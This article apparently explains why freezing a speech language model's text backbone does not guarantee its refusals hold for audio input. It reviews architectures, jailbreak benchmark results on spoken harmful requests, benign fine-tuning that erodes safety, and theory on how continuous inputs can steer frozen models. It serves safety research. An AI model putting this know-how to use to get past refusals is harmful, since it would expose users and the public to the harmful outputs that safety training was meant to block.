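# Why freezing a language model does not protect it from hostile audio

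## How does sound get into a frozen language model?

A speech language model is an AI system that takes spoken input and replies in text or speech. Developers usually build one by attaching a network to an existing text language model and training that network to convert sound into something the model can process. Many developers freeze the language model, which means they leave its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged.

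Freezing matters for safety because the model's refusal behavior is stored in its weights. Before releasing a chat model, developers put it through refusal training, which uses examples and ratings of replies to teach it to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. If nobody has altered the weights, the model responds to typed prompts as it did before, but this doesn't guarantee that it will handle spoken prompts as safely. In *JALMBench*, a benchmark covering twelve audio models, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that safety training done on text only partly carried over to audio.

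### From waveform to vectors

Sound passes through three components. The audio encoder, a trained network, turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The adapter, or projector, is a small trained network that maps those vectors into the language model's input space. The backbone is the language model itself, which processes the adapter's vectors together with text and generates the reply. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's models in the same three parts.

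Ultravox, an open-weight model for voice agents, is a convenient example because its developers publish the code. Suppose someone asks it a four-second question. The recording holds 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, so the question is a list of 64,000 numbers. Software then slides a 25-millisecond window along the list in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy at each step in a set of frequency bands, spaced to follow human hearing. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with one column per step.

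Ultravox takes its encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The original Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), used 80 frequency bands. Later versions use 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to recordings with several speakers. The four-second question therefore becomes a grid of 128 frequency bands by 400 time steps. Whisper's first layers halve the number of time steps, and the encoder puts out 200 vectors, each of width *d*. A complete Whisper would pass these to a decoder that writes a transcript, but Ultravox leaves the decoder out, so the system never turns the question into words.

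The adapter takes over here. In the code for version 0.5, Ultravox lays eight consecutive encoder vectors end to end, which leaves 25 long vectors, and passes each through two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Out come 25 vectors of width *D*, the width that the backbone expects of its inputs. Each covers 160 milliseconds of sound. In full:

64,000 samples → 128 × 400 spectrogram → 200 × *d* encoder vectors → 25 × 8*d* stacked vectors → 25 × *D* backbone inputs

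A tokenizer splits typed text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of *V* entries. The backbone stores a table with one row of *D* numbers, called a token embedding, for each entry. Each typed token selects one row, and typed text cannot put any other vector into the backbone's input. A prompt of *n* tokens therefore has at most *V*ⁿ possible forms, which is a vast but finite number.

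The program combines text and audio in a single matrix. A placeholder in the text prompt marks where the sound belongs. The program looks up the text tokens' embeddings as usual, then overwrites the placeholder's rows with the adapter's 25 vectors. From then on, the backbone applies the same arithmetic to every row. The audio input is continuous because the adapter doesn't round its vectors to the nearest token embeddings. They may fall between the rows of the embedding table or far from all of them.

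The adapter's output can vary continuously, but only within limits. In the default settings listed by vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the adapter's inner layer is 4,096 numbers wide, and the nonlinear function halves that to 2,048 before the last layer expands it to *D*. The output therefore always stays within a part of the input space that has at most 2,048 dimensions. The encoder restricts the possible outputs further. All the vector sequences that some sound can produce make up the system's reachable set, and an attacker who controls only the audio can only use sequences in that set.

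### Discrete tokens, continuous features and hybrids

Ultravox passes continuous features to its backbone, but some developers quantize the encoder's output instead. They replace each vector with the closest entry in a learned list and pass on only that entry's number. These discrete audio tokens join the backbone's vocabulary and get their own rows in the embedding table. The model then looks up sound the same way it looks up text, and the set of possible inputs is finite again. Peng and colleagues place SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice in this group. Among the models that keep continuous features, they count SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Freeze-Omni, which recur in the security literature.

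*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) compares the two designs and finds that quantization gives up precision for compactness, whereas continuous features keep fine distinctions of sound and timing. The choice also depends partly on the model's purpose. According to *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), text models adapted to process speech tend to use continuous features, while models trained to generate speech tend to use discrete tokens, with exceptions on both sides.

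Hybrid models combine continuous features with discrete tokens. According to the review of recent designs in *FireRedAudio* (FireRed Team, 2026), Kimi-Audio adds continuous Whisper features, number by number, to the embeddings of discrete tokens. Each token's embedding is fixed, but the Whisper features can vary freely, so their sum can too, and the model's input remains continuous. Only a model that takes in nothing but discrete audio tokens removes the continuous input. Many models use different formats for input and output, which can cause confusion, but the input format is the one that matters for hostile audio. Qwen3.5-Omni, for instance, produces discrete speech tokens but takes in continuous audio.

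Luo and colleagues expect continuous input to give attackers more opportunities, and Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens may better preserve the safety behaviour learned from text. The evidence for the second suggestion is thin. Peng and colleagues compare seven continuous models with only three discrete ones, and the models differ in many ways besides input format. Two of the discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, also handled speech poorly in general, and a model that can't make out a harmful request will seldom answer it.

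### Why developers freeze the backbone

*Freeze-Omni* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why developers freeze the backbone. The public speech models it reviewed had all altered their backbones to some degree. Further training on a narrow supply of speech tends to erase abilities that a model gained from text, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Avoiding this while still training the backbone would take on the order of a million hours of spoken questions and answers, which few groups can collect. Freezing the backbone avoids the problem and takes fewer resources. The team used 110,000 hours of transcribed speech, 60,000 multi-turn conversations and eight GPUs.

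They taught the system to take in speech in three stages. First they trained the encoder alone as an ordinary speech recogniser. Next they connected it to the frozen backbone through an adapter, and trained the encoder and adapter so that the backbone's output matched the transcript. The system could then transcribe a question but had not learned to answer one. In the last stage they froze the encoder and adapter too, and trained only a soft prompt, a few input vectors placed before each question and found by optimisation instead of being written in words. This was enough to switch the unchanged backbone from transcribing questions to answering them.

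In results from 2024, Freeze-Omni answered spoken questions less accurately than its backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered the same questions as text. It got 44.7% right against 45.1% on one set of general questions (Web Questions), 72.0% against 77.7% on another (LlaMA Questions), and 53.9% against 63.9% on a trivia set. Wang and colleagues call this the same level of intelligence, and the gap is smaller than the one they report for Moshi, a rival speech model. But ten points on trivia is a real loss, perhaps because unusual names are easy to mishear. The same weights gave different answers to some harmless questions depending on whether the questions came in as speech or text.

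Ultravox addresses that gap directly. Its developers train the audio parts by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Here the frozen backbone is the teacher. It runs twice on each training example, once on the text version and once on the audio version. Training then adjusts the audio parts so that the next-token probabilities from the audio run move towards those from the text run. If this succeeds, the model replies to a spoken request as it would to the same request typed, and it should refuse the same requests.

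The method compares replies, so the adapter's vectors need not resemble the token embeddings of the words spoken. It also compares replies only for the training recordings, which the current *Model Card for Ultravox* lists as speech recognition, translation and noise datasets. A sound unlike any of those can produce vectors for which nobody checked that the replies match. The developers also did not separately train the model to refuse spoken requests, at least in version 0.5. That version's *Model Card for Ultravox* states that it had no preference tuning, which is training on ranked replies that often teaches models to refuse.

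Freezing also makes it easy to switch to a different backbone, because developers need to train only a new adapter. According to the developers' notes in the *Ultravox* code repository, training version 0.4 takes two to three hours on eight H100 GPUs. For version 0.7, released on December 4, 2025, Ultravox (2025) switched from Llama 3.3 70B to GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters. The version 0.7 download contains only about 0.7 billion parameters.

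### Which weights actually changed

"Frozen" covers several arrangements, and some of the models that security researchers study most are not frozen at all. The table compares the two systems above with two older ones, described in *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) and *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Audio encoder | Adapter | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
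| Ultravox v0.7 (2025) | Fine-tuned | Trained | Frozen |
| Freeze-Omni (2024) | Trained, then frozen for the last stage | Trained, then frozen for the last stage | Frozen throughout |
| SALMONN (2023) | Two encoders, both frozen | Trained | Original weights frozen, with trained add-ons inside |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | Trained | Pooling layer only, in the published description | Trained |

The sources for the Ultravox row conflict on whether the encoder was frozen. The repository notes still describe it as frozen, but the model cards for versions 0.5 and 0.7 list it as fine-tuned. All the sources describe the backbone as frozen.

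SALMONN is the borderline case. Tang and colleagues left the stored weights of its backbone, Vicuna, unchanged but inserted LoRA modules, small trained matrices whose output adds to that of the original layers. A backbone with such modules no longer computes what the original did. The modules and the adapter together had about 33 million parameters, or 0.24% of the total, which was enough to change how the model behaved. After the main training, SALMONN sometimes did not follow its instructions and transcribed the audio instead. Reducing the strength of the LoRA modules restored its ability to answer questions and tell stories.

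Chu and colleagues list the parameters of both Qwen2-Audio's language model and its encoder as trainable, so the language model was not frozen. They later fine-tuned the system on instructions and on human preferences between replies. FireRedAudio (2026) also combines continuous input with a backbone that its developers trained further.

Security researchers also call a model frozen when its weights stay fixed while an attacker searches for inputs. All of these models are frozen in that sense, as is nearly any model in use, however its developers trained it. An attack on Qwen2-Audio can therefore show what hostile sound does to a model that does not change during the attack, but not whether freezing the backbone during audio training would have preserved its refusals, because its developers changed the backbone during that training. Freeze-Omni and Ultravox are frozen in both senses, so evidence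 from them bears on both questions.

Freezing the weights also doesn't hide how a model responds to its inputs. To train an adapter, developers calculate gradients, which measure how the frozen backbone's output would change if the incoming vectors changed slightly. Anyone who has the weights can calculate these gradients too.

### What an attacker knows, and what counts as success

An attacker with white-box access knows a model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies, as with a commercial voice service. Grey-box access is in between. For example, an attacker might know the encoder, because the developers took it from a public model, but not the backbone. Anyone can have white-box access to Ultravox, since its audio parts and backbone are both available for download.

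Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge, often another language model, counts as successful. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each reply from 1 (safest) to 5 (most unsafe) and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. When people checked 180 of these verdicts, the false-positive rate was 1.7%. The definition of an attempt varies more than the quality of the judging. One method in their benchmark puts each harmful request in 40 persuasive wordings and counts a success if any of them works. A 90% success rate with 40 wordings per request shows much less control over the model than 90% with a single recording.

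## Why can refusals fail when no weight has changed?

Developers usually train and test refusals only on text, so a frozen model may refuse a harmful request in writing but comply when the same request is given as audio.

### The same function on more inputs

The backbone is a function *f* that takes a sequence of *D*-dimensional vectors and returns a probability for every possible next token. Its weights determine *f* for all such sequences. Let *T* be the set of sequences made up entirely of token embeddings, which are the only sequences that typed text can produce.

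Refusal training changes the weights based on how *f* behaves on members of *T*, and safety testers then check *f* on other members of *T*. Few developers go beyond *T*. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), models that take in more than text typically inherit their safety from the language backbone, with little safety training on the new kinds of input. A developer knows only that the frozen model refused nearly all the harmful requests in *T* that anyone tried.

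The encoder and adapter together form another function, *A*, which turns a recording *a* into a sequence of vectors. Ignoring any text around the recording, the backbone computes *f*(*A*(*a*)), and *A*(*a*) generally lies outside *T*. Freezing ensures that audio training doesn't change the value of *f* at that point. But nobody checked that value before audio training, because nobody had an adapter that could reach it. Two backbones could give the same output for every typed prompt but different outputs for *A*(*a*), and no test on text would show which of them a developer had frozen.

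This argument shows only that refusals can fail. Because *f* is continuous, any sequence close enough to a refused typed request gets almost the same next-token probabilities, and so is almost certainly refused too. The distance that counts as close enough varies from model to model, and continuity alone doesn't determine it.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's whole input is a point (*x*, *y*), and the model refuses whenever this score is positive:

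*s* = *x* − 1 + *cy*

Here *x* is how harmful the request is, and *c* is one of the model's weights. All text has *y* = 0, while sound can have other values.

For text, the score *s* is *x* − 1 whatever the value of *c*. A typed request with *x* = 2 scores 1, so the model refuses it, and one with *x* = 0.5 scores −0.5, so the model answers it. Training on text can't adjust *c*, because the derivative of *s* with respect to *c* is *y*, which is zero for every text example.

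Now someone speaks the harmful request, and the adapter places it at (2, −1). The score is 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the score is 0.8 and the model refuses. If *c* is 1.5, the score is −0.5 and the model complies. The two versions of the model behave identically on all text. Freezing the model preserves the value of *c*, which safety training did not set.

Distance from the text also matters. With *x* = 2, the score falls to zero at *y* = −1/*c*, which is about −0.67 when *c* is 1.5 and −5 when *c* is 0.2. So the apparently safe version also fails if some sound can produce a *y* below −5. Whether any sound can do that depends on the reachable set.

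The example exaggerates how little text can influence a weight. A real vocabulary has many more entries than the input space has dimensions, so text probably varies in every direction and influences every weight more than it influences *c*. But *T* still consists of separate points, and training constrains *f* at and near the points it covers, leaving a lot of the space between them unconstrained.

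### What freezing does guarantee

If a user types a request and sends no audio, a frozen backbone computes exactly what it did before anyone attached an adapter, provided the surrounding prompt is the same. Typed jailbreaks therefore work exactly as well as they did before.

This also gives outsiders a way to check whether a backbone stayed frozen. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) put harmful questions to several audio models from 2023 and 2024 and to the text models underneath them. Qwen-7B-Chat, which they took as the backbone of Qwen2-Audio, gave at least one harmful reply in five tries to 8.10% of typed questions, while Qwen2-Audio did so for 20.95% of the same questions. If the backbone had stayed frozen, the rates would have matched, apart from chance and differences in the prompt. The gap fits the account of Qwen2-Audio's developers that they trained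 the language model along with the audio parts.

The guarantee no longer holds once audio accompanies the text. In another test, Yang and colleagues typed the harmful questions and attached between 2 and 14 seconds of silence or random noise, keeping the weights and the typed words the same. For Qwen-Audio, a model from 2023, the share of questions that drew a harmful reply changed by up to 32.58 percentage points from the rate without audio. Random noise also affected the two SALMONN models, released the same year, but silence had little effect on them. This can happen because a language model's attention layers combine information from the whole input, so an audio vector can alter how the model processes the words beside it.

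### Does imitating the text model solve the problem?

The most serious objection is that adapters don't produce arbitrary vectors. If developers train an adapter to imitate the text model, as Ultravox's developers do, the text model's refusals should also apply to speech.

*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a thorough version of this approach. The team built DiVA, the Distilled Voice Assistant, on a frozen Llama 3 and trained the audio parts on about 3,500 hours of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Training reduced the distance between the adapter's final vectors and the token embeddings of the transcript. It also reduced the distance between the backbone's state after processing the recording and its state after processing the transcript. These states are the vectors from which the backbone calculates its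 next-token probabilities. Since the last layer is frozen too, equal states give equal probabilities. To save computation, the team compared only the states used to predict the first token of the reply.

They then trained versions with only one of the two distances. When they matched the input vectors alone, the model often produced incoherent text, even after the distance had become small. Being close to the right token embeddings was not enough to produce the right behaviour, so continuity may protect a refusal only within a small distance of those embeddings. When they matched the backbone's states alone, the model answered spoken questions well but ignored typed instructions. When asked in writing to translate speech, it replied in the requested language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the version trained with both distances.

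Training an audio encoder to imitate text input does preserve the model's refusals when the audio is ordinary speech. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested DiVA on 520 harmful requests, both as text and as synthetic speech. DiVA refused 99.23% of the text requests and 98.27% of the spoken ones.

The objection is weaker against inputs chosen to break the match. Let *g*(*a*) be the gap between the backbone's output for a recording *a* and its output for the transcript. Training lowers the average of *g* over the training recordings. If that average is ε, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε/δ of those recordings can have a gap larger than δ. With an average gap of 0.001, for example, at most one recording in 500 can have a gap above 0.5. This is reassuring for people whose speech resembles the training recordings, but it offers little protection from an attacker,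 who can search for the one exception they need.

The average also leaves out sounds unlike the training recordings. Held and colleagues suspected that matching outputs alone would work less well on unfamiliar inputs, which was one reason they also matched the input vectors. Matching both may widen the range of sounds on which DiVA behaves like Llama 3, but it does not constrain how DiVA behaves outside that range.

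A speech model that imitates its backbone also copies the backbone's faults. Llama 3 tends to answer yes when asked whether a text is funny, almost regardless of the text, and DiVA answered yes for over 90% of clips on tests of both humour and sarcasm. By the same logic, wording that gets past Llama 3's refusals in writing would probably work on DiVA when spoken.

### What happens when people simply ask aloud?

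The mildest test of a model's safety with speech is to read a harmful request aloud. The weights stay fixed, and the person controls only the words, without altering the recording to mislead the model. In published results, models comply with anywhere from almost none to most of these requests.

The best-known figure, an average attack success rate of 69.14%, is at the high end. Yang and colleagues reported it in 2025 for spoken questions put to four open audio models from 2023 and 2024. They used 350 questions in seven categories of harm, read by a synthetic voice, and added a typed instruction asking for detailed steps. They asked each model every question five times, with random variation between replies, and counted a success if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged any of the five replies harmful. Counting each attempt separately lowers the average to 51.4%.

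The table gives the share of questions that drew at least one harmful reply in five tries. All three columns include the request for detailed steps.

| Audio model | Original backbone, typed question | Audio model, typed question | Audio model, spoken question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio (2023) | 21.81% | 44.00% | 77.24% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 21.81% | 28.48% | 56.67% |
| SALMONN-7B (2023) | 80.86% | 63.90% | 67.33% |
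| SALMONN-13B (2023) | 76.38% | 70.29% | 75.33% |

Yang and colleagues also reported an average safety drop of 45.15% for the two Qwen models relative to their text backbone, which is the average difference in percentage points between the first and last columns. About 22 of Qwen-Audio's 55 points and about 7 of Qwen2-Audio's 35 appeared when the questions were still typed. The rest came with the switch to speech, but the developers had retrained the language model in at least Qwen2-Audio. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of speech on a frozen backbone.

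The SALMONN models provide even less evidence about lost refusals. Their backbone, Vicuna, had no safety training, and it answered written harmful questions at least as readily as SALMONN answered spoken ones. Half of the models included in the 69.14% average had few refusals to lose.

Other tests of Qwen2-Audio found much lower failure rates. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that it refused 96.73% of requests, whether typed or spoken. They used different requests, added no instruction to give detailed steps, and identified refusals by looking for stock phrases in the replies. The instruction alone seems to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues sent Qwen2-Audio the audio without any text, its failure rate fell from 56.67% to 25.43%. Counting single attempts instead of the worst of five lowers that to 10.06%, close to the 7.3% that Peng and colleagues measured with one reply per request.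 Most of the apparent disagreement about this model comes from how strongly each team prompted it to comply and how many attempts they made per request.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) likewise reports only small differences in toxicity between replies to the same prompts in audio and text. Phi-4's replies tended to be more toxic when the prompt was audio, and Qwen2's when it was text.

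Plain speech seems to weaken refusals only slightly in systems whose backbones really were frozen. DiVA's refusal rate dropped by about one point in Chen and colleagues' test. Peng and colleagues found that harmful replies rose from 5.3% for typed requests to 7.7% for spoken ones in DiVA, and from 9.8% to 13.0% in Freeze-Omni. Both systems date from 2024.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports more recent refusal rates for harmful spoken requests. DeSTA2.5-Audio, which has a frozen backbone, refused 87%, and a 2024 version of Ultravox refused 83%. Among other recent models, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them and Voxtral refused 60%. There are no matching rates for typed requests, so the requests that DeSTA and Ultravox answered may be ones their backbones would also have answered in writing. DeSTA also has the advantage of giving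 its backbone a written transcript along with the audio features. The samples look small, since Audio Flamingo 3's rate of 68% corresponds to 41 refusals out of about 60 requests.

Some models refuse far less often when requests are spoken instead of typed. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 test, LLaMA-Omni refused 98.46% of typed requests and 11.35% of spoken ones, while VITA refused 95.19% and 26.73%. The test counted refusal phrases, which overstates the danger somewhat because an irrelevant reply also counts as a failure to refuse. But Peng and colleagues, who judged the content of the replies, still saw LLaMA-Omni's harmful replies rise from 9.6% with text to 58.9% with speech. LLaMA-Omni's developers had tuned its language model, so it is not an example of freezing. However, the same weights produced both its typed and spoken results, which shows that a text test can reveal little about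 how a model handles speech.

Some models that take images fail to refuse harmful requests even when they recognise the harm. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that, across four open models, refusals of unsafe inputs fell by an average of 31.61% when the input combined images and text instead of text alone. Yet between 83.05% and 97.67% of replies showed that the model had recognised the harmful intent.

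### Harmless training with a frozen encoder

A similar split appears in audio models when developers freeze the encoder and train the language model. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (April 2026), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested what happens when a well-meaning user adapts a finished model with harmless recordings. In Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, they left the audio encoder unchanged and trained small LoRA modules inside the language model.

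The data came from four collections, including 6,083 spoken factual questions from speakers with 11 regional accents. For each run, the team trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of a collection. The team chose the recordings either at random or by their similarity to harmful requests, using one of several measures of wording or sound. The closest recordings sounded harmless to a human listener. By one acoustic measure, a question about when researchers developed the polio vaccine was close to a request for help with hacking.

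Before this training, the models gave harmful replies to between 0.19% and 7.69% of the 520 spoken requests in AdvBench, a standard set. Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.62% to as much as 87.12% after training on the quarter of the factual questions whose wording was closest to harmful requests. The highest rates with the same collection were 37.69% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 32.12% for Audio Flamingo 3. Accuracy on a separate reasoning test changed by no more than 5.3 points, so the models still worked.

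The results vary widely, and the 87% figure is an extreme. With randomly chosen recordings, Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.38% after training on a quarter of the data, 2.88% after half and 32.69% after three quarters. On another set of 939 harmful requests, its rate started at 14.16% and never rose above 27%. Two other collections left Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on AdvBench below 2%. All the harmful requests used one synthetic voice, which may have affected the measures based on sound.

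The encoder was frozen and does not produce the refusals, so their loss must come from the trained modules in the language model. Freezing the backbone would have prevented this loss.

The two-dimensional example suggests how harmless audio could do this. A harmless spoken question at (0.5, −1) scores −0.5 − *c*. Training the model to answer such questions more confidently lowers the score by raising *c*. Once *c* passes 1, the model also answers the harmful spoken request at (2, −1), while its responses to text stay the same. Training on typed questions would not change *c*.

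Audio Flamingo 3 behaved much like this. When Roh and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the questions as audio, its rate of harmful replies rose from 7.69% to 20.19%. When they used transcripts of the same questions, the rate fell to 2.12%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on text (16.35%) than on audio (9.42%). Roh and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their adapters. They say that Audio Flamingo 3 compresses sound into a region of the input space far from text, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni passes on the encoder's output almost unchanged, so that audio and text overlap. This explanation is plausible, but results from two models aren't enough to confirm it.

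Roh and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' activations pointed along a refusal direction, which is linked to whether the model refuses. In one late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the measurement fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the audio questions, and to 8 after three quarters. They conclude that the model still detects harmful content but no longer acts on it. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, because they calculated each direction by comparing requests that the original model refused with requests that it answered, and the original Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one.

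## How much can a continuous input make a frozen model do?

Researchers first used continuous inputs to adapt language models with less compute than retraining takes. They found that a few well-chosen vectors could make a frozen model perform a new task, and later that a single vector could make one write out more than a thousand tokens of a chosen text. These results measure how much control an attacker would have if they could set a model's input vectors freely.

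### Adapting a model without changing it

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors, in front of the embedded text. They left the model's weights unchanged and used gradients to adjust only these vectors until the model gave the right answers on a set of training examples. In this method, called prompt tuning, the same prompt is then used for every input of a task.

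"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" tested prompt tuning on five sizes of T5, a Google language model, using eight language-understanding tasks. In the smaller models, prompt tuning did worse than retraining all the weights. The gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters, even though prompt tuning adjusted over 20,000 times fewer numbers. Prompt length also mattered less in large models. Most sizes needed about 20 vectors to do well, but the largest gave strong results with one.

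Prompt tuning could not always override what a model had learned. T5's original training taught it to fill gaps in text, using special markers in both its input and its output. When Lester and colleagues tuned prompts for that version, some mid-sized models scored 0% on many of the tasks because they never produced a valid answer. Training the models further on ordinary text mostly fixed the problem.

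Prefix tuning gives the designer more freedom. In a normal model, the input vectors enter at the bottom, and each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) added a few positions before the text and optimised the vectors at those positions in every layer, instead of letting the model compute them. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, they matched full retraining at turning tables of data into sentences, while training 0.1% as many numbers. They also tested BART, another older model, on news summaries, measuring overlap with summaries written by people. A prefix of the same size scored 35.05, and full retraining scored 37.25.

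Li and Liang point out that vectors at the input can do everything a text prompt can do and more, and that vectors at every layer can do more still. A speech model's adapter supplies vectors only at the input, so results on prompt tuning apply to audio more directly than results on prefix tuning. Prefix tuning results overstate what a sound could achieve because they rely on vectors at every layer.

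### What the theorems assume

A universality theorem states that a fixed model can approximate any function in some large class, given the right prompt. Such a theorem would be alarming if it applied to the chat models people use, but most published ones apply to models designed for the proof.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) consider functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. They prove that, for any permitted error, a single transformer (the type of network behind current language models) can approximate every function in this class to within that error, given a suitable prompt of fixed length for each function. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and uses the prompt to pick one.

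Suppose, for example, that the input and output are each a point in a square, rounded to a 10 × 10 grid. A function assigns one of 100 outputs to each of 100 inputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ possible functions. A prompt of 100 vectors, each rounded to the same grid, also has 100¹⁰⁰ possible forms, which is enough to write out the whole function as a table with one vector for each input. The transformer then only has to look up the right entry, and Wang and colleagues construct one that does. The proof gives no reason to think that training on text would produce such a transformer.

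Other theorems have similar conditions. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a result for prefix tuning that needs only one attention head (the part of a layer that lets one position draw on others) but a depth proportional to the sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves a version with short prompts for an eight-layer transformer whose first layer contains a specially designed function.

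Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. Their network has one attention layer with random, untrained weights. They prove that, with probability one, a suitable soft prompt exists for any function *f* that satisfies |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖^α for some α between 0 and 1, on a smooth, bounded domain.

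The prompt works by storing examples. Each of its *n* vectors encodes a sample point *xᵢ* and the function's value there, *yᵢ*. Given a query *x*, the network returns approximately this weighted average:

Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(−‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2*h*²)

Samples near the query get the most weight, and *h* sets how near they must be. Attention already computes averages with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai only have to solve a set of linear equations to find prompt vectors that produce the right weights.

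Reducing the error takes many more vectors, and they may also have to be much larger. For a function on a two-dimensional surface with α = 1 and noisy samples, the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so the error shrinks only as 1/*n*^(1/4), while the vectors' size can grow as √*n*. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many vectors, each up to 100 times as large. The network also returns a single number, not text. The theorem shows that control through the input doesn't depend on anything learned in training, but it gives no estimate of how much control the input has over a real chat model.

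### Can some input produce any output?

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that, for almost all settings of the weights, GPT-style transformers are surjective over continuous inputs, meaning that every possible output comes from at least one input. Safety training changes the weights, but it would have to land on an exceptional setting to remove this property.

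The reason lies in how these models build their layers. Each step normalises a vector *x*, applies some function *F* to the result, and adds the outcome back to *x*:

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *F*(LN(*x*))

Normalisation, written LN, keeps its output within a fixed size, so the length of *F*(LN(*x*)) is at most some constant *M*. To produce a target *y*, an input must satisfy *x* = *y* − *F*(LN(*x*)). The right-hand side is always within distance *M* of *y*, so it defines a continuous map from the ball of radius *M* around *y* into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is an input that produces *y*. Every target therefore has an input, which makes the step surjective, and a stack of surjective steps is also surjective.

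Given this theorem, nobody can cite a model's architecture and safety training as proof that a refusal holds for every continuous input. However, Jiang and Haghtalab stress that the theorem only proves that an input exists, and an attacker may have no practical way to find it. The theorem also assumes that the whole input sequence can vary freely, whereas a speech model places fixed text around the audio.

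### Limits on what one soft prompt can do

Wang and colleagues also prove that for some tasks, no soft prompt works, whatever its length. They take a one-layer transformer and two training examples that end in the same token, *x₀*, but require different outputs there. When the layer processes *x₀*, the prompt contributes a vector whose direction depends only on *x₀* and the prompt, so only the vector's strength can differ between the two examples. They choose the examples so that no single direction gives both answers. Retraining part of the same layer easily gets both right.

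This doesn't contradict Hsu and Lai, whose query is itself the token that changes. It does depend on the model having only one layer, because a deeper model can mix the earlier tokens into *x₀* before it reaches the prompt again. For deeper models, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker limit. If each part of every layer shrinks the differences between its inputs, two different inputs can never lead to the same output, so no prompt can make the model do a task that requires this. Whether a layer meets the condition depends partly on the size of the prompt's vectors. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a model from 2023, the soft prompt's vectors kept growing during tuning until the error stopped falling, which is consistent with larger vectors having more influence.

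Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a limit in a trained network. They trained a small transformer to predict coin tosses on sequences from many coins, each with a random bias. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the best possible predictor for such sequences gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss.

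They then looked for a prompt of six items that would make the frozen network predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt in the network's own vocabulary is six invented tosses. With no heads, the formula gives 1/8, or 12.5%, and with one head it gives 2/8, or 25%. No choice of six tosses gives 20%, and a search through all 64 possibilities confirmed that none made the network predict this coin perfectly. A soft prompt of six vectors did, and it still worked well on sequences four times as long as those used for tuning.

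The soft prompt failed at a different task, in which each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Neither 6 nor 25 vectors brought the network to the best possible predictions, although some ways of retraining the weights did. Genewein and colleagues explain this by treating a prompt as evidence. More evidence can narrow the network's estimate to one particular bias, but it can't narrow it to exactly two. They acknowledge that the theory strictly covers only prompts made of ordinary tokens, so for soft prompts the limit is an experimental finding.

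These limits matter less to an attacker. They arise when one prompt has to produce the correct output for many different inputs, but an attacker who wants an answer to a single request can optimise for that request alone.

### Why words are harder to optimise

Someone who can only type must build a prompt from a fixed vocabulary, so they cannot improve it by small steps in the direction a gradient indicates. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) gave the first proof of how difficult it can be to choose a hard prompt, meaning one made of ordinary tokens. Given a transformer, a set of questions with desired answers, and a limit on prompt length, finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question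 and answer.

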